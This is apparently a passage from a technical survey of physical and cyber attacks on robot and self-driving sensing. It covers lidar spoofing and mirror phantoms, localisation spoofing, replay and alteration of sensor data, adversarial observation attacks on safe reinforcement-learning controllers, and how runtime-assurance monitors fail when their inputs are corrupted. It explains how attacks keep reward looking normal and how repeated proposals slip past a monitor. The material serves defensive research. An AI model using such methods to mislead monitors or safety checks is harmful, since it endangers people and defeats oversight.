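The success rates understate the difference between the first two rows. At 60 km/h, a car that first detects an obstacle at 40 m has 1.2 seconds before it must brake, while one that first detects it at 20 m must brake immediately.

A human drove the car in the 60 km/h tests, which measured the output of the lidar and its detector. The Autoware vehicle moved at little more than walking pace, to avoid damage. The tests show that a laser can hide an object from a fast car's lidar and that driving software will steer into an object hidden this way, but no single test showed both. Sato and colleagues also assumed that the road is straight and flat and that the attacker knows the lidar's height.

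In the mirror tests, Autoware first labelled the phantom "unknown" but still treated it as an obstacle. As the reflecting area grew, the label changed to "car", at 65% and then 74% confidence. At some angles the phantom appeared before the car reached the turn, and at others only when the car was a few metres away, which caused an abrupt stop. Autoware's main detector used lidar alone, so the experiment did not test whether a camera would have prevented the stop.

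Yahia and colleagues produced collisions only in the CARLA driving simulator. With all three mirror arrangements they reported, the simulated car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill within roughly a second after a phantom appeared, and the car behind ran into it. The following car used a basic rule for keeping its distance, so the simulation doesn't show how often a human driver or an automatic braking system would also fail to stop in time.

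### Attacks on the car's own position

Many self-driving cars use lidar to work out where they are. In *scan matching*, software shifts and turns the latest point cloud until it best fits an earlier one or a stored map. False points skew this fit. Suppose 900 real points fit best with no correction and 100 false ones fit best with a shift of 0.5 m. A simple least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives a shift of 0.05 m. At ten scans a second, the error grows by half a metre every second unless something corrects it.

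*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a car may leave its lane after a position error of only 0.29 m on an ordinary road or 0.74 m on a motorway. In experiments with real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three localisation programs tested.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked mainly in places with few distinctive structures, because the walls and corners in a city or building provide many correct points that outweigh the false ones. Nagata and colleagues designed false points that all push the position estimate in the same direction. In simulated attacks on recorded routes, their method caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the older method.

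In indoor tests with a real laser, the new method succeeded in nearly 100% of runs with each of three localisation programs. The team ran the software 100 times on each recording with different random settings, so the 100 runs are not 100 separate attacks. The target was a sensor rig resembling a small robot that did not steer by the false position. Nagata and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the lidar's scanning pattern, and they expect the attack to be less effective against newer sensors.

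### Coding the laser pulses

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random. To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to know when the sensor will send its next pulse. An uncertainty of 200 nanoseconds spreads the false points over 30 m, so they no longer form a car. Sato and colleagues say that random timing makes synchronisation virtually impossible. They tested phantoms at 60 km/h on the assumption that some cars still use older sensors. But an attack that only has to drown out real echoes doesn't need precise timing.

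*Pulse fingerprinting* is designed to reject light from other sources. The lidar appears to send pairs of pulses separated by a particular interval and to accept only echoes with the same interval. Fingerprinting greatly weakened an earlier attack that hides objects. Sato and colleagues then developed a stronger attack, which removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high on all three lidars they tested, even with fingerprinting.

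Manufacturers could use a more complex code, but it would need more pulses. Doubling the number of pulses doubles the average laser power, which could harm people's eyes. If the manufacturer keeps the power constant, each pulse is weaker and the lidar's range decreases. No code of this kind protects against a mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own pulse.

Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, proposed a different check, which looks for signs of spoofing in the raw light signal before the sensor turns it into points. Nagata and colleagues object that commercial lidars typically don't give access to this signal.

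### Checking for consistency over time

A real car moves smoothly and blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. A phantom may flicker, jump or leave the background visible behind it, and software can look for these signs. Zhang and colleagues list several such checks but give no success rates. They expect the checks to work because many attacks are imprecise or intermittent. But an attack that succeeds 96% of the time leaves fewer gaps to detect, and a mirror's phantom can look stable because it is the image of a real surface.

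For localisation, Nagata and colleagues measured how well a consistency check works. Their defence compares the movement calculated from lidar with the movement calculated from motion sensors and wheel rotation, which false laser light doesn't affect. It combines the differences in direction and speed into one score:

D = w₁ · E_direction + w₂ · E_speed

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the alarm threshold come from simulated attacks. When D exceeds the threshold, the software ignores the lidar position and uses the motion sensors to track the car from the last trusted position. After the attack, it restarts lidar localisation.

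In simulation, the system detected 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The 96% depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test moments were under attack, the two figures imply a false alarm in about 4% of normal moments. On a road where one moment in 10,000 is under attack, the same detector would produce about 400 false alarms for each correct one.

The fallback also works only for a short time. If the car travels at 15 m/s with a heading error of 0.1°, its estimated position drifts sideways by 2.6 cm a second and reaches the 0.29 m limit after 11 seconds. Nagata and colleagues add that good weights are hard to choose for a route the designers don't know in advance. The method suppresses abrupt errors well, but it may not detect a slow drift, the same difficulty as with gradual satellite spoofing.

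### Comparing different kinds of sensor

The benefit of sensor fusion depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose that a laser hides an obstacle from the lidar in 96% of frames, and the camera independently misses it in 5%. A car that responds when either sensor detects an obstacle misses this one in only 4.8% of frames, but it also responds to every phantom obstacle in the lidar data. A car that responds only when both sensors agree ignores lidar phantoms, but it also ignores any real obstacle that either sensor misses. In this example, it would miss the hidden obstacle in more than 96% of frames.

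Yahia and colleagues propose software that flags strong disagreements between sensors and slows the car. They haven't built it, and they acknowledge that sensors often disagree even when there is no attack. At night, a camera can miss an obstacle that the lidar detects correctly, so software that ignored the lidar detection as false would create a new danger.

The researchers tried a thermal camera. In its images, the spot where the lidar detected a phantom car was the same temperature as the ground, and the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt. They give no detection rate. The contrast may disappear on a hot day, and thermal cameras have too little resolution to show small or distant mirrors clearly.

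Benchmark tests in Zhang and colleagues' survey confirm that fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, but attackers can adapt. One team made physical objects that neither the camera nor the lidar detected properly. Another falsified only the lidar data, in places where the fusion software gave the lidar more weight than the camera. A second sensor therefore helps most if the attacker can't influence it and the software doesn't let the first sensor's data override it.

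### How practical the danger is

It used to be reasonable to regard lidar spoofing as a laboratory problem because the laser was hard to aim at long range. At 100 m, an aiming error of 1° misses the target by 1.7 m, and earlier equipment could not follow a moving car at that distance. The 2025 road tests showed that this difficulty can largely be overcome on a straight, flat road when the sensor is known. Mirrors avoid the aiming problem, but they were tested at low speed and in dry weather.

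It is still unclear whether sensor fusion would stop these attacks. The phantom that stopped Yahia and colleagues' car had to deceive only a lidar detector, and very few of the attacks in the survey were tested against a second kind of sensor. The most plausible danger is a false stop at low speed, because a car designed to be cautious may brake even if only one sensor detects an obstacle. To cause a high-speed collision with a hidden object, an attack would have to defeat every relevant sensor until it was too late to brake, and nobody has demonstrated that on a complete self-driving car.

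Zhang and colleagues' survey describes no road crash that investigators have attributed to forged lidar or camera signals, but it covers research papers rather than accident records, so such a crash could have happened without appearing in it. An attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards. People at the scene can't see infrared light, an attacker can remove a mirror used to mislead the sensors, and the car's list of detected objects may show only an ordinary obstacle or an empty road. To identify the forgery, investigators would need the raw sensor data and an independent record of the scene, such as video from another vehicle.

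## Readings altered or copied between sensor and robot controller

Unlike a laser that deceives the sensor itself by creating a phantom car, an attacker with access to the cable, radio link or software between the sensor and the controller can interfere with readings that were measured correctly. Cryptography prevents or exposes much of this interference, but it doesn't help once the attacker is inside the robot's own computer, where even small changes to the readings can make a controller unsafe.

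### Copying, replay, blocking and alteration

An attacker who *copies* the readings sent by radio from a glucose sensor to an insulin pump learns the wearer's glucose levels but doesn't change any dose. In a *replay*, the attacker records readings on an afternoon when glucose is steady and sends them again at night while the real level falls. *Blocking* stops the readings from reaching the pump. *Alteration* changes a reading, say from 60 to 160, so that the pump delivers insulin when it should stop.

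Encryption scrambles each message with a secret key so that an eavesdropper can't read it, but it doesn't necessarily prevent alteration. With some common ciphers, changing one bit of the scrambled message changes the same bit of the decrypted reading, so an attacker can falsify a number without being able to read it.

Authentication closes this gap. The sensor uses a secret key k to calculate a short tag from each message m, and sends both:

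tag = MAC(k, m)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag calculated from a message and a secret key. The pump repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and a 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

An old message still has a valid tag, so authentication alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying it. The sensor therefore includes a sequence number in each message before it calculates the tag, and the pump rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last. But if an attacker delays every message by half an hour and keeps them in order, the pump still accepts the readings, which are genuine but half an hour old. A time stamp exposes the delay if the sensor's and pump's clocks agree.

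| Interference | Encryption | Authentication | Sequence number | Time stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | hides the content | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Alteration | not reliable | exposes it | no effect | no effect |
| Replay | no effect | no effect | exposes it | exposes it if the message is old enough |
| Delivery in order but late | no effect | no effect | no effect | exposes it |
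| Blocking | no effect | no effect | shows the gap afterwards | shows how old the last reading is |
| A false condition at the sensor | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

None of these measures gets readings through when someone jams the radio, so the pump still needs a fallback. The last row covers accurate readings of a condition that someone has created on purpose. If a person holds an ice pack against a room thermostat, the sensor sends a fresh, correctly signed reading of 5°C and the heating comes on. The tag proves which device sent the reading and that nobody changed it, but it doesn't prove that the room is cold.

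The protection also lasts only from when the sensor adds the tag until the controller checks it, so malicious software on the controller's computer can change the reading after the check. Many older industrial systems lack even this protection because they have little computing power or bandwidth.

### Finding a replay by its missing trace

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop, according to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016). Replayed readings can pass an ordinary fault detector because they were recorded during normal operation.

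In 2009, the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed attacks that replay old sensor readings to the controller. Their work led to a defence called *watermarking*, which adds a small random signal to the controller's actions and checks the readings for its effect. Replayed readings fail this check because they contain the effect of an earlier signal.

In the lane-keeping example, suppose that bumps and gusts push the car sideways by a random amount n_t, typically 2 cm per step. The controller adds a random nudge w_t of its own:

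y_{t+1} = y_t − 0.1 · o_t + w_t + n_t

It knows w_t, so it can predict the next reading and calculate the prediction error:

e_t = o_{t+1} − 0.9 · o_t − w_t

If the readings are genuine, e_t equals n_t. Replayed readings contain the nudges w′ and the bumps n′ from the time of the recording, so the error becomes

e_t = w′_t − w_t + n′_t

When an attacker replays old sensor readings, the average squared difference between the readings and the controller's predictions rises from σ_n² to σ_n² + 2σ_w². Here σ_n is the typical size of the random bumps to the robot's motion, and σ_w is the typical size of the random nudges the controller adds to its commands. If both are 2 cm, the average rises from 4 to 12 cm². Without the nudges, the average is 4 cm² with or without a replay, so the controller can't detect the replay.

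The nudges make the car wander more, and smaller nudges take longer to reveal a replay. The times below assume ten readings a second and a threshold that catches about 98% of replays and raises false alarms in fewer than 1% of tests.

| Typical size of the nudge | Typical distance from the lane centre | Time to detect a replay |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.6 cm | never |
| 1 cm | 5.1 cm | about 29 s |
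| 2 cm | 6.5 cm | about 4 s |

If the replayed readings show a centred car, the crosswind from the earlier example pushes the real car to the line in about eight seconds. Only the larger nudge exposes the replay before then.

In *Detecting integrity attacks on SCADA systems*, Chabukswar, Mo and Sinopoli applied their analysis of falsified signals and a countermeasure to a chemical plant and a simplified power system. Later work tries to reduce the loss of control quality that watermarking causes. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) mentions a scheme that adds the watermark only periodically. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) looks for the best trade-off between detection and control quality when engineers have to estimate the system's behaviour while it runs. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) makes the watermark from the controller's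 own earlier state estimates, using a random delay. In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (2020), Ferrari and Teixeira filter the sensor readings before transmission and reverse the filter at the receiver. This method adds no noise to the controller's actions, but it checks only the link between sensor and receiver.

A watermark added to the controller's actions tests the whole loop, from the command through the physical world to the reading. It can expose an attacker who has stolen the keys, or one who plays a recorded video in front of the camera. But an attacker who knows how the system behaves and can see some live signals may be able to calculate readings that contain the current watermark. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a watermark that is more robust to this attack.

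Watermarking also fails to detect an attacker who adds a small amount δ_t to the genuine reading. The altered reading still contains the watermark's effect, and the prediction error becomes n_t + δ_{t+1} − δ_t. A constant δ_t cancels out, and one that changes slowly is hard to distinguish from bumps in the road.

### A model of altered readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe such attacks with a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ for future rewards, and probabilities p for the next state given the current state and action. The new model adds a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may present when the true state is s. The attacker's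 rule ν picks one of them:

o_t = ν(s_t), where ν(s_t) is in B(s_t)

a_t ~ π(· | o_t)

s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t)

The policy π chooses its action from the altered reading, but the next state depends on the true one. For example, if a car's GPS position is wrong, the car may plan a route that looks clear and drive into a wall. The set of readings the attacker can choose from, B(s), usually contains every reading that differs from the truth by at most ε in each component. The attacker picks the most harmful of these every time, whereas sensor noise is random.

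When an attacker can alter a robot's sensor readings, engineers can in principle calculate the worst-case score of a fixed policy. Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one that is best in every situation. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle that blocks either the left or the right lane. It scores 1 for passing and 0 for crashing, and the attacker can swap "left" and "right" in the reading. Always driving left guarantees a pass when the right lane is blocked, and always driving right guarantees one when the left lane is blocked, but no policy guarantees a pass in both cases. So no single policy has the best worst-case score in both.

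| Policy | Worst score, obstacle on the left | Worst score, obstacle on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reading | 0 | 0 |
| Always steer right | 1 | 0 |
| Always steer left | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Following the reading scores 1 in both cases when there is no attacker, but no policy is best in both when there is one. Choosing at random then also has an advantage over fixed rules, because none of them scores at least 0.5 in both cases. It never has this advantage in an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues prove both points with a three-state example. Training can't solve this problem, because the altered reading no longer contains the information the robot needs.

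### A small change near a threshold

If the attacker can shift a reading only slightly, the damage depends on how sharply the policy responds to the change. Suppose a robot brakes fully, but only when its distance reading is below 10 m, and an attacker can shift the reading by 0.2 m. At a true distance of 9.9 m, the attacker can raise the reading to 10.1 m, so the robot doesn't brake. The shift can change the decision only between 9.8 and 10.2 m, so the robot brakes at most 0.2 m late. The designer can compensate by raising the threshold to 10.2 m.

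A network with many inputs is more vulnerable because small shifts in the inputs add up. Suppose the decision depends on a weighted sum of 100 inputs, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.1 in the most harmful direction, the sum changes by 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical change is only 0.1. Testing with random noise can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a deliberate attack.

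A smoother response limits the damage. If braking increases steadily from nothing at 11 m to full force at 9 m, a shift of 0.2 m changes it by at most 10% of full force. Zhang and colleagues encourage such responses by adding a penalty during training. For a policy that gives one definite action for each reading, it is, up to a constant factor,

penalty = κ · Σ_s max |π(s) − π(ŝ)|, with ŝ in B(s)

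The penalty is the sum, over the states in a training batch, of the largest change in action that an allowed alteration can cause. A state at 9.9 m adds 1 to the penalty with the hard threshold and 0.1 with the gradual response. The drone policy trained on false positions had a similar penalty. A policy can avoid either penalty by ignoring its input, so the weight κ has to be moderate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss in expected score:

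loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

R_max is the largest reward in one step, and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the limit is about 19,800 times D. Two expected scores can't differ by more than 200, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.01.

In practice, smoothing helped much more than this loose limit guarantees. The table uses one of the method's two versions and gives average scores for three simulated walking robots, without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks.

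| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

With smoothing, the humanoid lost 8% of its score under attack, but the hopper still lost 60%. Simply training on attacked readings worked badly. A hopper trained with attacks in half of the steps scored only 174, even when it was not under attack.

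In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range lowered an ordinary policy's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible, −21, while a smoothed policy still scored 21. These tests cover only the attacks the team tried, and a stronger attack may exist. The follow-up *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains the policy and an attacker in alternation.

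### Why safety training can make reward misleading

*Safe reinforcement learning* trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate *safety cost*, such as the number of steps above a speed limit, within an allowance. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that an attacker can make a robot exceed this allowance by altering its observations so that it earns more reward. Any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must exceed the allowance, because otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. When such policies exist, the best safe policy also uses its whole allowance, which leaves no margin.

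Suppose a robot earns one point per metre and has learned to drive at exactly its speed limit of 1.5 m/s. If an attacker lowers the speed reading by 0.1 m/s, the robot speeds up to 1.6 m/s. It then earns 7% more reward while breaking the limit at every step, so an alarm triggered by a drop in reward would not go off.

### Attacks on safety-trained robots in 2026

Most earlier attacks of this kind required the controller's internal values or many trial inputs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that required neither. The attacker had 20 recordings of safe runs and could practise in a matching task environment that reported the task reward. The attacker used these to build a stand-in for the controller and to estimate which states were unsafe, without being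 told the safety rule.

Copied readings can thus help an attacker prepare alterations, provided the recordings include the robot's actions. When the team used recordings of a different controller doing the same task, the typical damage was almost unchanged.

The attacker still needed a lot of access during the attack. At every step, it could read the current observation and change every number in it by up to ε. Authentication would prevent such changes on a cable, but not in software that runs after the authentication check.

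The team tested five simulated tasks, with 50 runs per setting. The first four tasks lasted up to 300 steps and the last up to 1,001. The table shows results for the largest alteration in the main comparison. The limits differ between tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Task | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe steps per run, no attack | Unsafe steps per run, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
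| CarCircle | crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive (road driving) | exceeding 10 km/h | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Smaller alterations did less damage. In CarRun, the smallest caused only 1.88 unsafe steps per run. The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and alteration size.

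In MetaDrive, the reward was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 for the three alteration sizes, close to its normal value of 256.5, so an operator who watched only the reward would hardly have noticed the speeding. In DroneRun, the reward rose from 829 to 964 as the unsafe steps increased from 9 to 256 per run. Both values are below the 1,137 that the drone earned undisturbed, so an alarm based on reward might have sounded, but the more dangerous attack would have appeared milder.

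The total number of unsafe steps can also be misleading. In DroneCircle, as the alterations grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26% and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total fell at the larger alterations because the runs were shorter. A monitor therefore has to track the rate of violations and early endings as well as the total.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern when several learned controllers share a task. In one test, six controllers operated a simulated robot hand. When an attacker with full access to the networks altered the readings of three controllers, the safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4, but the reward stayed well within the usual variation between runs (627, compared with 619 normally). Random noise of the same size caused no safety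 cost.

Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the controllers' predicted safety cost with the actual cost, but they haven't tested this. The comparison would need readings that the attacker can't alter. In the speeding example, the altered reading is exactly 1.5 m/s, so a monitor that uses it counts no violation.

### The test on a real robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its software compressed each camera image into 128 numbers and appended the measured speed and rate of turn. The attacker changed these 130 numbers inside the computer and didn't interfere with the camera.

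The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, typically after 93 of 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 runs with random changes of the same size. Two simpler attacks with the same access made it leave the track in 10 of 25 runs.

The team didn't alternate attacked and normal runs, so conditions such as lighting or battery charge could have differed between them, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large contrast. Leaving the track carried a penalty and ended the run, so the reward would have revealed this attack, but only after the robot had gone off.

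### Which defences worked

The team attacked six versions of the controllers that other researchers had trained to resist altered readings. The table gives the average safety cost per run when readings were altered by up to 0.10.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
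| Against attacks that raise safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothed, basic version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothed, against attacks that raise safety cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed, against attacks that raise reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Training on attacked or noisy readings without smoothing helped in CarCircle but made the controller more vulnerable in DroneRun. Smoothing reduced the damage in every case shown. However, a smoothed controller in DroneRun earned a reward of only 553 when undisturbed, about half the 1,137 earned by an ordinary controller. The team excluded one smoothed drone because it earned almost nothing even without an attack. Each combination had only one trained controller, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

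The owner of a robot could also add errors to recordings before releasing them. This usually weakened the attack in DroneCircle, but in DroneRun it made attacks with small alterations 2.4 to 25 times as damaging.

In CarRun, controllers trained with a different safe-learning method kept a larger safety margin by driving more slowly, and earned only 7% to 15% less reward. They took no unsafe steps when readings were altered by up to 0.10. At 0.20, they took 29 to 68 unsafe steps per run, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller.

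## When the safety monitor's own inputs are corrupted

Smoothing and slower driving made the simulated robots harder to attack, but neither kept them safe against alterations of every size. Engineers can also leave a learned controller unchanged and add a monitor that switches to a fallback when danger is near. This approach, called *runtime assurance*, pairs an unverified controller with a verified monitor and a verified fallback. The glucose shield and the barrier rule for drones follow the same pattern. But the monitor also depends on sensor readings, which can fail in all the ways described so far.

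### An architecture for risky upgrades

In the 1990s many factories kept outdated control software because one mistake in an upgrade could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers install a new controller while the plant is running. If the new controller drives the plant towards its safe limits, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers trust.

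In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. The researchers invited the audience to insert bugs into the new control software, and they report that no bug could make the balancing worse than before. Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design behind this demonstration to a process used in making computer chips in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

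Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody can verify is safe to use if a simple check confirms that its output is in order. If the check fails, a slow, verified program takes over. With a physical system, it may be impossible to check whether a command is correct, but the switch can check whether the fallback could still recover the system after the command.

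This suits neural networks because nobody has to verify the network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used a version of it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Where the switch has to act

A system can be within its safety limits even when no controller can keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on.

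For a car at speed v whose fallback brakes at a rate b, a distance D from the wall is recoverable if

D ≥ v² / (2b)

At 20 m/s, with braking at 7 m/s², D must be at least 28.6 m. The switch must act earlier because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² in between. By the next check, the car may have travelled 2.0 m and may need 29.4 m to stop. The switch must therefore act at about 31.5 m.

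A larger margin is safer but interrupts the learned controller more often. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters monitors a human pilot in the same way. In tests, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, so that it doesn't interfere with an alert pilot. In a dive that loses 200 m of height a second, an altitude error of 300 m uses up that whole margin.

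### The premise behind the switch

The 1995 Simplex report assumes that "the plant states are observable and controllable." *Observable* means that the sensor readings, collected over time, determine the state. The switch can protect the system only if its estimate of the state is accurate enough.

Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 10 m too far. The switch acts when the reading is 31.5 m, but the wall is only 21.5 m away. The fallback brakes as designed, and the car hits the wall at about 36 km/h. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10 m, they can raise the threshold to 41.5 m. But if the reading freezes at 60 m, the switch never acts.

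The calculation also assumes that the car brakes as expected. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If worn brakes slow the car at only 3.5 m/s², it needs 57 m to stop, and a switch set to 31.5 m acts far too late even with perfect readings.

Simplex designs often give every component the same readings. In the drone system of *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data. The design works well against a software fault in the complex controller, because the simple one runs different code, but it doesn't help against a false reading that misleads both controllers and the switch. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes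 more generally that separating the monitor from the controller does not establish that they are independent. The safety case also has to examine the sensors, power supply, processors, memory, communication and timing that they share.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. With a failed navigation system, the same function could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. Software can check whether components still send regular signals and whether their values are reasonable, but a component that regularly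 sends plausible false values passes both checks.

Switching the monitor off is acceptable on an F-16 because a trained pilot is normally in control. If a learned controller flew the aircraft using the same failed navigation system, switching off the monitor would remove the only safeguard when the controller was most likely to make a mistake.

### Random misses and shared causes

When errors are random, engineers can measure how often they occur and estimate the risk. Suppose a vehicle encounters an obstacle a million times, its policy acts dangerously in 1,000 of these encounters, and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions. If the policy and the monitor fail independently, 10 dangerous actions get through.

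Now suppose that the policy and the monitor use the same camera, and dirt on the lens hides the obstacle from both in 100 of the million encounters. That is a common-cause failure, and it changes the result as follows:

| Per million encounters | No shared cause | Shared dirty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Policy acts dangerously | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Monitor would miss a danger | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Both fail | 10 | 110 |
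| Both fail, if the monitor's own errors are ten times rarer | 1 | 101 |

Testing each component separately hardly reveals the problem, because their individual failure rates rise by only 10% and 1%. An engineer who multiplied those rates would expect 11 joint failures instead of 110. Improving the monitor's software barely helps, but if the monitor used a radar with the same 1% miss rate, the dirt would affect only the policy, and about 11 dangerous actions would get through.

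Shared causes matter even more when the target is strict. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹). A policy that fails once in 10,000 hours and a monitor that misses one in 100,000 of those failures seem to meet that target together, but they do so only if shared causes are much rarer than one in a billion hours.

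Random misses can also accumulate when a controller is allowed to try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k unsafe proposals is

1 − 0.95^k

If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe action and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% for 10 unsafe proposals and 92% for 50. If one shared error decides all the answers, the chance stays at 5%. If engineers know nothing about how the errors are related, they have to allow for up to 50% with 10 proposals. A planner that keeps proposing actions until the monitor accepts one can therefore get an unsafe action through even without malicious intent.

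Wan and colleagues suggest that the monitor compute the set of allowed actions before the controller proposes one. Engineers then limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe action, and the limit holds whichever controller chooses from the set.

Even this method can't distinguish states that produce the same readings. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Wan and colleagues prove that

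α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of allowing something unsafe, β is the chance of failing to allow a useful action, and δ measures how different the readings from the two states are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (never the same). If the readings are identical and the designers accept a 1% risk, the monitor must fail to allow the useful action at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.5, the minimum falls to 49%. A better sensor can raise δ, but a better algorithm working on the same readings can't get around the limit.

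### Errors that somebody chooses

Engineers can't measure in advance how often an attacker will cause errors. In the dirty-lens example, they can use a million ordinary encounters to estimate how often dirt covers the camera, but not how often or when somebody will cover it on purpose. The attacker can wait until the policy is about to make a mistake, so multiplying the probabilities of a covered camera and a policy mistake gives no useful estimate of the risk.

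Researchers in *secure state estimation* replace the rate with a count. They assume that an attacker controls at most q sensor channels and can make those channels report anything, and they ask whether the remaining readings still determine the state.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) give the classical result for linear systems without noise in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. A decoder can recover the state despite q corrupted channels only if, after removal of any 2q channels, the remaining channels would still determine the state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls this property *2q-sparse observability*.

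The number is 2q because a false explanation can also fit the readings if q channels are assumed to be corrupt. Suppose four identical sensors measure one distance and read 20, 20, 30 and 30 m, and up to two of them may be corrupt. The distance could be 20 m, with the last two sensors corrupt, or 30 m, with the first two corrupt. Adding a fifth sensor makes it possible to identify the true distance, because only the true value can then appear in three readings.

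| Identical sensors | Corrupted sensors it can correct | Corrupted sensors it can reveal by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

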